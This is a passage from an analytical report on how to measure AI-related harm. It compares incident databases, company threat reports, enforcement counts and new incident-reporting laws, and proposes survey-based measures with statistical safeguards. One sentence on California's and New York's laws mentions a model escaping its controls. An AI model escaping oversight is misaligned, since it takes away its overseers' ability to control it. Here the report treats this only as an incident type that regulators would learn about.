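The case reports contain more detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Without the tip, OpenAI might have reported one fewer case, but the group would have done at least as much harm.

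The number of cases is a poor measure of misuse. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network has no standard size, and the total depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs and how many tips they receive.

Adding up different companies' cases could also count the same operation twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several AI models at different stages of an operation, so two companies could each record it as a case while neither sees all of it.

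Anthropic and Google publish similar investigations. Booth describes Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. Mengesha and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by Google's threat intelligence team on how attackers use AI to exploit software vulnerabilities.

Publishing such reports can make a company look worse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to create content critical of the US, including an edited image of a data centre. The same campaign appears to be the subject of entry 1580 in the AI Incident Database, which covers China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to influence US debates about AI policy. A company that found similar misuse but didn't disclose it would probably have no entry.

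### Six claims, source by source

The table shows which claims each source can support on its own. "Company counts" are account bans and reports to NCMEC.

| Source | A harm occurs | At least this many cases occurred | Enforcement activity changed | Harm changed | One company is worse than another | An intervention worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if verified | Yes, after checking entries | No | No | No | No |
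| OECD monitor | Yes, if verified | Only after heavy cleaning | No | No | No | No |
| MIT tracker | Yes, if verified | Yes, after checking entries and labels | No | No | No | No |
| Threat reports | Misuse, and sometimes harm | Yes, for misuse | Single actions only | No | No | No |
| Company counts | Misuse, and sometimes harm | For actions, not victims | Partly | No | No | No |
| Digital Services Act reports | Rule-breaking, and sometimes harm | For actions, not victims | Partly | No | No | No |

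One confirmed case is enough to show that a harm occurs, but the incident databases also include allegations and near misses. Few entries are reliably labelled as one or the other, so analysts have to read the underlying reports. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), only 214 incidents had been classified under a scheme that separates actual from potential harm. Threat reports show what users tried to do with a model, and bans and removals show that a company thought someone had broken its rules. Evidence from victims, courts or hospitals would show whether anyone was hurt.

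A source can support the claim that at least a given number of cases occurred only if it counts distinct, confirmed cases in a single unit. The OECD monitor needs the most cleaning, as the fall from 77 entries to three cases shows. The MIT tracker needs an extra check because its language model can put an incident in the wrong category. Threat reports support statements such as "OpenAI found at least 40 networks". Company counts and Digital Services Act reports give minimum numbers of actions, but counting victims would require identifiers that link those actions to people and events.

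Company counts and Digital Services Act reports can support the claim that enforcement activity changed if the counting rules stayed the same, though the Digital Services Act reports need extra caution where they disagree with the EU's database. Incident databases don't record enforcement systematically, and threat reports describe only selected actions, so neither can support it. To know whether enforcement became more effective or there was more misuse to catch, an analyst would also need the detection rate.

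None of the sources can establish that harm has changed, because reporting, detection and exposure change too. A very large change in their figures can still suggest whether harm rose or fell. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use of AI rose eightfold from 2022, more than any other type. At least part of that rise is most likely real, since convincing deepfakes became much easier to make, but the eightfold figure isn't an estimate of how much harm grew. A victim survey repeated with the same questions, or a labelled random sample with a fixed definition, would provide that estimate.

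Incident counts alone cannot show that one company is worse than another. A company may have more incidents because it has more users, attracts more press coverage or discloses more. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. But according to the study, media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies.

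Missing developer names make such rankings even less reliable. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Suppose company A has 30 incidents, company B has 20, and another 30 have no known developer. If B's tools were behind more than 20 of those 30, B would overtake A.

Company counts and Digital Services Act reports show which company the figures come from, but not how much that company missed. Comparing companies fairly would require data on exposure, shared definitions and an independent estimate of each company's detection rate.

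Current dashboards cannot reliably show whether an intervention worked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, points out that people seldom report cases where safeguards work. Entries could also fall after a new safeguard because journalists have lost interest, and new entries can concern harm that occurred before the safeguard. On 1 December 2026, the OECD monitor added an incident about New Mexico suing xAI over sexual images that Grok had generated. The entry doesn't say when the images were generated, so an analyst who used the lawsuit's date could wrongly conclude that restrictions xAI introduced in January had failed.

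Threat reports can't show that a ban ended a group's misuse, because the group may move to another company's model. Company counts and Digital Services Act reports also can't show how much harm would have occurred without the intervention. Giving a safeguard to some users or regions later than others would make it possible to estimate this, if someone measured harm the same way in both groups.

### Where these sources are useful

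Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so severe that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. This is convincing for broad categories, as long as the bound and the claim measure the same thing. A few confirmed suicides establish a minimum number of deaths, but they are almost no help in estimating how many conversations went badly. The researchers' estimates of that number run into the millions, so the lower bound from news reports barely narrows the range, though it would be more useful if reporting improved.

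Incident databases can also provide an early warning. In 2024, journalists were already reporting on people who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. OpenAI didn't publish its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning until October 2025. An analyst who waited for company data before investigating would have lost many months. False alarms waste little time by comparison, since an analyst can read a day's entries in the OECD monitor in a few minutes.

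The sources are most informative about how harms happen. The Cambodian group switched between scams as opportunities arose, so a dashboard that counts romance and investment fraud separately could show one falling and the other rising when the same people had only changed their story. That suggests targeting the group's accounts and payments as well as each type of scam. Atherton's search in Kosovo is valuable for a similar reason. It found cases that the international press had mostly ignored, although it also made comparisons between countries invalid.

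### What mandatory reporting will add

New laws will reveal some incidents that journalists can't see, but mostly to governments. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

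California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) apply to only a handful of frontier AI developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines for reporting an incident as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

The thresholds exclude most of the harms in this field. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Taiwanese romance scam, which allegedly took about $28 million from more than 20,000 people, falls far below that level, as does a deepfake that ruins one person's life.

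Within their scope, the laws could help regulators learn that someone had stolen a model or that a model had escaped its controls, which a company might otherwise never disclose. Regulators could then warn other developers and count confirmed cases. Outsiders will learn much less, because neither state requires companies to make the reports public. California's emergency services office must send the governor and legislature an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to compare companies.

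Even regulators will have to interpret trends in reports carefully. Reports will rise when a law takes effect and companies learn what it covers, as happened with the REPORT Act. A developer that monitors closely will also find more incidents to report than one that rarely looks. Regulators could account for these effects if they also collected information on usage and on how each company searches for incidents.

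Some harms are unsuited to incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of sexual deepfakes, which are common enough for population surveys to detect, and conversations about self-harm, which are usually too private for anyone to report. For both, they recommend prevalence surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

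## How to build a measure that supports its claims

Surveys and company data could support stronger claims than today's dashboards do if someone designs the measure before collecting the data. The first decision is whether to publish one number or several.

### One number or several

The OECD handbook quotes a description of two camps, the aggregators and the non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real, and that it attracts media interest and therefore policymakers' attention. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights in a composite arbitrary. Alkire writes in *Measures of Human Development* that institutions build international indices to attract attention, expose poor performance and encourage change, which are reasons an aggregator would accept.

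*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators of progress. The group accepts that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. GDP is narrow, but people can easily compare it between countries and years. The group therefore also recommends developing a few headline figures, and argues that combining indicators makes trade-offs more explicit, but its members could not agree on any particular figure.

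Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi led a commission on the same subject that reported in 2009. The chairs of its successor group, in recommendations that the OECD published, wrote that "No single metric will ever provide a good measure" of a country's health, even if the only concern is how the economy works. They wanted a dashboard covering material conditions, quality of life, inequality and sustainability. (Stiglitz also sat on the 2026 group, so the camps overlap.)

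Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calls an index a "mashup" if its builder can choose the components and weights freely, limited only by the available data. An index that adds up account bans, user reports and lawsuits would be a mashup, whereas GDP takes its weights from economic theory, which uses prices. Ravallion credits the Human Development Index with drawing attention to things that markets don't supply well, and doesn't want to abolish mashups, but objects that governments act on the separate components. Suppose one region loses a lot of money to voice-clone fraud but has few deepfake victims, and another has the reverse. Both could score 50 on a harm index, so a government choosing between bank warnings and victim support would need the separate figures for fraud and deepfakes.

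For AI harm, the case for reporting separate measures is currently stronger than the case for combining them into one figure. A single figure gets attention, but that doesn't make it a valid measure of harm. The CyberTipline's count of AI-related reports also got attention, and most of those reports came from Amazon's scans of its training data. The people who would use a harm measure also seem to want separate figures. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 professionals in AI risk and safety and found a consistent need to know which harms are becoming more frequent or severe. One headline figure for each type of harm would meet that need and still be short enough for a newspaper. A combined total can be added if the harms share a unit or if readers can see and change the weights.

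### Designing the measure

Designers should first define a construct for each type of harm, before anyone looks at the data. Sexual deepfakes need at least two, one for how often people see them and another for how many people they injure. Each definition should settle borderline cases, such as drawings and swimsuit pictures, and stay the same when a platform changes its rules. It should also specify whether the measure is gross or net of the harm that AI prevents. Mengesha and colleagues think a full analysis should subtract the prevented harm, which for chatbots might include harm averted by conversations that steer someone towards a crisis line.

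The next step is to set the anchor, which for content on a platform is prevalence estimated from a labelled random sample of views. The anchor is useful only if the labelling stays consistent, so each quarter's batch should include items from earlier quarters, without telling reviewers which ones they are. These repeats should include many known deepfakes and many harmless images that look like deepfakes. If reviewers start to label the old items differently, the analyst can correct for the change before anyone announces a trend.

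The designer then sets up separate measures of exposure, enforcement and injury.

| Measure | Sexual deepfakes | Voice-clone fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Total content views | Calls and messages from scammers that reach people |
| Enforcement | Removals, bans, views before removal | Blocked calls, frozen payments |
| Injury | People who learn that someone has made a deepfake of them | People who lose money, and how much |

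The harm figure excludes enforcement. Measuring exposure requires separate data collection. For example, Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trajectory of voice-clone fraud only by using everyone at risk as the denominator, instead of the people scammers targeted, and they consider that denominator weak. A survey that asked people whether they had received such a call and whether they had lost money would supply both the number targeted and the number who lost money.

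Severity weights apply only to confirmed harm events:

$$H = \sum_k w_k n_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of confirmed events of type $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of one such event. Confirmation could be a court finding, a medical record, a bank refund or a survey answer that meets the definition. A banned account, a refused prompt or an unproven allegation gets no weight, though each can appear in its own table. The publisher should calculate $H$ with several defensible sets of weights, and announce a rise or fall only if $H$ moves in the same direction under every set.

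Every estimate needs an interval that covers sampling error, labelling error and any correction for a change of method. A count of removals from a platform's own logs is exact as a count of actions, but it needs an interval when it is used to estimate how many deepfakes there were.

Finally, the publisher needs a rule for withholding figures, and should state it before seeing the results. One possible rule is to announce that something rose or fell only if

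$$|\log \hat{r}| > 1.96\,s + \log b$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the later figure divided by the earlier one, $s$ is the standard error of its logarithm, and $b$ is the largest factor by which the method of recording could plausibly have shifted. If the method is known to be stable, $b$ is 1 and this is an ordinary significance test.

In the two-quarter example, user reports doubled from 500 to 1,000. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and if reports are independent, 1.96 standard errors come to 0.11. The rule therefore allows a claim about harm only if $b$ is below 1.8. Nobody could guarantee that $b$ is that low after the report button was made easier to find, so the publisher withholds the claim. It should still list the withheld figure and the reason, because a company could otherwise use the rule to hide bad news.

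### When the method changes

Forms, policies and classifiers will change, and forbidding changes would be worse than accepting them. To keep the series comparable after a change, analysts can run the old and new methods side by side for a while and use the overlap to link the two parts.

Using a ratio to link figures from the old and new methods can give wrong results even with perfect data. Under this approach, if the new method gives a figure 20% lower than the old one in the overlap quarter, the analyst multiplies all earlier figures by 0.8. Suppose the classifier discussed earlier, which catches 90% of deepfakes and whose specificity rose from 0.996 to 0.997, is used when true prevalence is 0.224% in an earlier quarter and 0.112% in the overlap quarter.

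| | Earlier quarter | Overlap quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old classifier flags | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| New classifier flags | 0.50%, if anyone had run it | 0.40% |
| Earlier figure, linked by ratio | 0.48% | |
| Earlier figure, linked by difference | 0.50% | |

Subtracting 0.1 percentage points gives the right answer here because the number of false alarms barely depends on prevalence. Multiplying would be right if the new classifier caught a larger share of real deepfakes and false alarms were negligible. One quarter of overlap isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. It is safer to keep samples from earlier quarters, where the law allows, and relabel them with the new method.

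Each link also adds error to every earlier figure. If each link has an independent standard error of 5%, a figure from four changes ago has an extra standard error of about 10%. This is a good reason to group small changes and make them once a year.

How the old and new versions should overlap depends on what changed. An old detector can keep running on the same posts as the new one, without removing anything, so engineers can count what it would have found. The same user can't be given both versions of a report form, so the platform should give the new form to a random half of users first. If both halves see similar content, the ratio of their reporting rates links the old measure to the new one.

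The publisher should also keep a public log of every change, with its date, the signals it could affect and the result of the overlap. In its minimum reporting standard for countries, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP similarly calls for documentation of known limitations, breaks in series and changes of method.

Frequent rule changes make trends harder for users to interpret, as crime figures for England and Wales show. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) describes a 2017 rule that required police to record two crimes in some cases where one was harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour. A 2023 review reversed the rule. Police forces welcomed the reversal, but the two changes would have raised counts of these offences in 2017 and lowered them in 2023 even if offenders' behaviour had stayed the same.

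### Checking against outside data

Crime statistics for England and Wales come mainly from police records and a household survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers the survey the best source for long-term trends in the crimes it covers. For many types of crime, the regulator considers police records a better indicator of police activity than of crime. However, police records give better insight into some rarer and more harmful crimes, such as homicide.

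Inspectors measure the size of the recording problem by checking what share of reported crimes end up in the records. That share rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in the inspections of 2021 and 2022. If the number of reported crimes had stayed the same, this improvement would have raised recorded crime by about 15%.

Comparing two sources can reveal a problem without revealing its cause. A 2023 analysis found that the survey and the police records had diverged, and a year later the statisticians still didn't know why. The survey also had problems with response rates, which left it without official accreditation in May 2024, although a later page from the Scottish Police Authority describes it as accredited.

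No survey of AI harm is as established as the crime survey. For deepfakes, the closest is the ten-country survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which put the share of victims at 2.2%. If its roughly 16,000 respondents were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points overall and about 0.7 points for a country with a tenth of the respondents. Detecting a one-fifth fall in the share of victims within one country would take about 16,000 respondents there in each round.

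False positives matter in surveys too. If one in 100 people who weren't victims said yes by mistake, and every victim answered correctly, a measured rate of 2.2% would mean a true rate of about 1.2%. Follow-up questions about what happened would catch some of these mistakes. A survey meant to track change should also ask about the past 12 months, because the share of people who have ever been victims falls very slowly even if the abuse stops.

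Child abuse researchers already use both surveys and detection counts. Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Light Index on Global Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, report the two separately. They point out that a drop in detected material can be bad news, because encryption may have hidden the material. Surveys measure victims' experience more directly, but their results arrive late. The 2026 update, for example, covers studies published up to the end of 2024.

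The survey estimates from Stevenson and colleagues can't yet validate a deepfake measure. They group deepfakes with real images taken or shared without consent, so a rise in one could hide a fall in the other. They also accept general-population studies with as few as 100 respondents, which is reasonable when pooling many studies of common harms. But at a rate of 2.2%, a sample of 100 would contain about two victims. Adding a standard deepfake question to existing national surveys would probably be the cheapest improvement.

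Money lost is the natural outside check on a measure of AI-enabled fraud. Fraud counts in England and Wales come from a national reporting centre and two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, according to *Crime outcomes in England and Wales*. Several sources help because a victim who never contacts the reporting centre may still tell the bank. But the official fraud statistics have quality problems, and the government published an action plan to address them in *Improving the quality of fraud and computer misuse statistics* (2025). Fraud records also may not show whether the scammer used AI. To estimate the share of cases that involved AI, investigators could interview a random sample of victims each year and look at any surviving messages or recordings.

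Hospital records can show whether self-harm injuries rose, regardless of what any AI company discloses, but a doctor may not know that the patient had been talking to a chatbot. If a few hospitals asked every self-harm patient the same question about chatbot use, their records would provide better evidence of AI's role than national totals that leave this out.

### When people have a reason to move the number

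In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its National Statistics quality mark from police-recorded crime figures for England and Wales. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) reports that the police figures and the crime survey had been diverging for a decade, and that serving and former officers had told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated their figures. The Authority's chair, Andrew Dilnot, told the Public Administration Select Committee that official reports had raised concerns about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08.

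The committee's own report that April found strong evidence that police under-recorded crime, especially sexual offences, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). Full Fact's *Police crime figures* quotes the report's diagnosis, "the subordination of data integrity to target-chasing". The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* partly defends targets, arguing that a few can improve performance if police use them carefully.

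Restoring trust in the figures has been slow. *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Pullinger, 2015) mentions 16 requirements for getting the mark back. The figures still didn't have it in May 2024, more than ten years after the decision to remove it.

Regular inspections improved the records, and all nine forces that the Office for Statistics Regulation spoke to said inspections had been instrumental. But some forces also began to record doubtful cases for fear that an inspector would fail them for leaving one out, and the inspectorate estimates that several forces now over-record crime. This is predictable because accuracy is measured as the share of reported crimes that police record. That share measures sensitivity but not specificity, so a force could score 100% by recording everything. An auditor of AI platforms should therefore re-label random samples of both what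 the platform counted as harmful and what it didn't.

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that the country's president had ordered quick action on its low rank. The minister picked the key indicators and improved the ranking markedly with a few simple laws, but admitted that the laws were unlikely to do much for the country's development. The indicators measured rules on paper, and a study that Ravallion cites found virtually no correlation in Africa between such rules and what small firms reported. A survey of firms would have caught this problem, but an audit of the data would not have, because the minister hadn't falsified anything.

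The people who compiled the ranking faced the other kind of pressure. The World Bank ended the report in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had changed data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The Bank's former chief executive disputed that finding. The changes had moved China from 85th to 78th place in the 2018 edition, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. The compilers needed employers who had nothing to gain from any country's rank, because surveying firms wouldn't have prevented these changes.

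If a harm index affected an AI company's licence or share price, the company would be tempted to respond in all of these ways. It could hide the report button to cut user reports, or automatically play harmless clips to add views and lower the measured prevalence of harmful content. It could also clean up the content it expected reviewers to sample. Drawing the sample after the quarter ends, with random numbers from an outsider, would make this cleanup much harder.

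Crime statistics offer a model for dividing the work, including some gaps to avoid.

| Job | Crime in England and Wales | A possible arrangement for AI platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | 44 police forces | Companies |
| Collate | Home Office | A regulator |
| Publish | Office for National Statistics | An independent statistics body |
| Audit the records | Policing inspectorate | Auditors who can open individual records |
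| Judge the statistics | Office for Statistics Regulation | A reviewer with no role in producing them |

The Office for National Statistics is two steps away from the police and can't see individual records, so it can check little more than whether the totals are consistent. Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics* quotes the UK Statistics Authority's 2014 view that the statisticians knew too little about the data's quality to fully inform users of its limits. The Home Office sees the records but can't tell whether police recorded the right crime, and for most forces nobody knows how accurate recording is between inspections. For a measure of AI harm, the publisher should have access to individual records with names removed, and a small sample should be audited every quarter instead of a large one every few years.

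Separating these jobs makes it harder for one organisation to distort a figure, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen construct. For example, five independent bodies could count removals perfectly and still not know whether anyone was hurt.

### The two-quarter example under this design

Suppose the platform in the invented example had 10 billion views in each quarter and labelled 400,000 of them, using the better of the two stratified samples described earlier. It would publish these figures, with 95% intervals in brackets:

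| Figure | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of views showing a sexualised deepfake | 0.010% (0.0089–0.0111%) | 0.008% (0.0070–0.0090%) | Down 20% (6–32%) |
| Reports per 10,000 deepfake views | 5 (4.4–5.7) | 12.5 (10.9–14.3) | 2.5 times (2.1–3.0) |
| User reports, as a count of complaints | 500 | 1,000 | Doubled |
| Removals, as a count of actions | 400 | 1,200 | Tripled |

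The first row is the headline. The platform would list the following as withheld:

| Withheld | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Change in shares | Too few labelled shares for a useful interval |
| Why people reported more | Everyone got the new button at once, so its effect can't be separated from that of crueller images |
| Number of deepfakes, and the share that the platform found | The sample covers views, not posts, and the detector changed |
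| Number of people injured | No victim survey |
| Comparison with other platforms | No shared anchor |
| Combined index | The direction depends on whether removals count as harm |

With only 100,000 labelled views per quarter, the platform also could not report whether the headline figure had risen or fallen. It could fill some of the other gaps at almost no cost by giving the next version of the report button to half of its users first and by running the old detector in the background for a quarter. Finding out how many people were injured would require a survey, which other platforms and the government would have as much reason to fund as the platform does.
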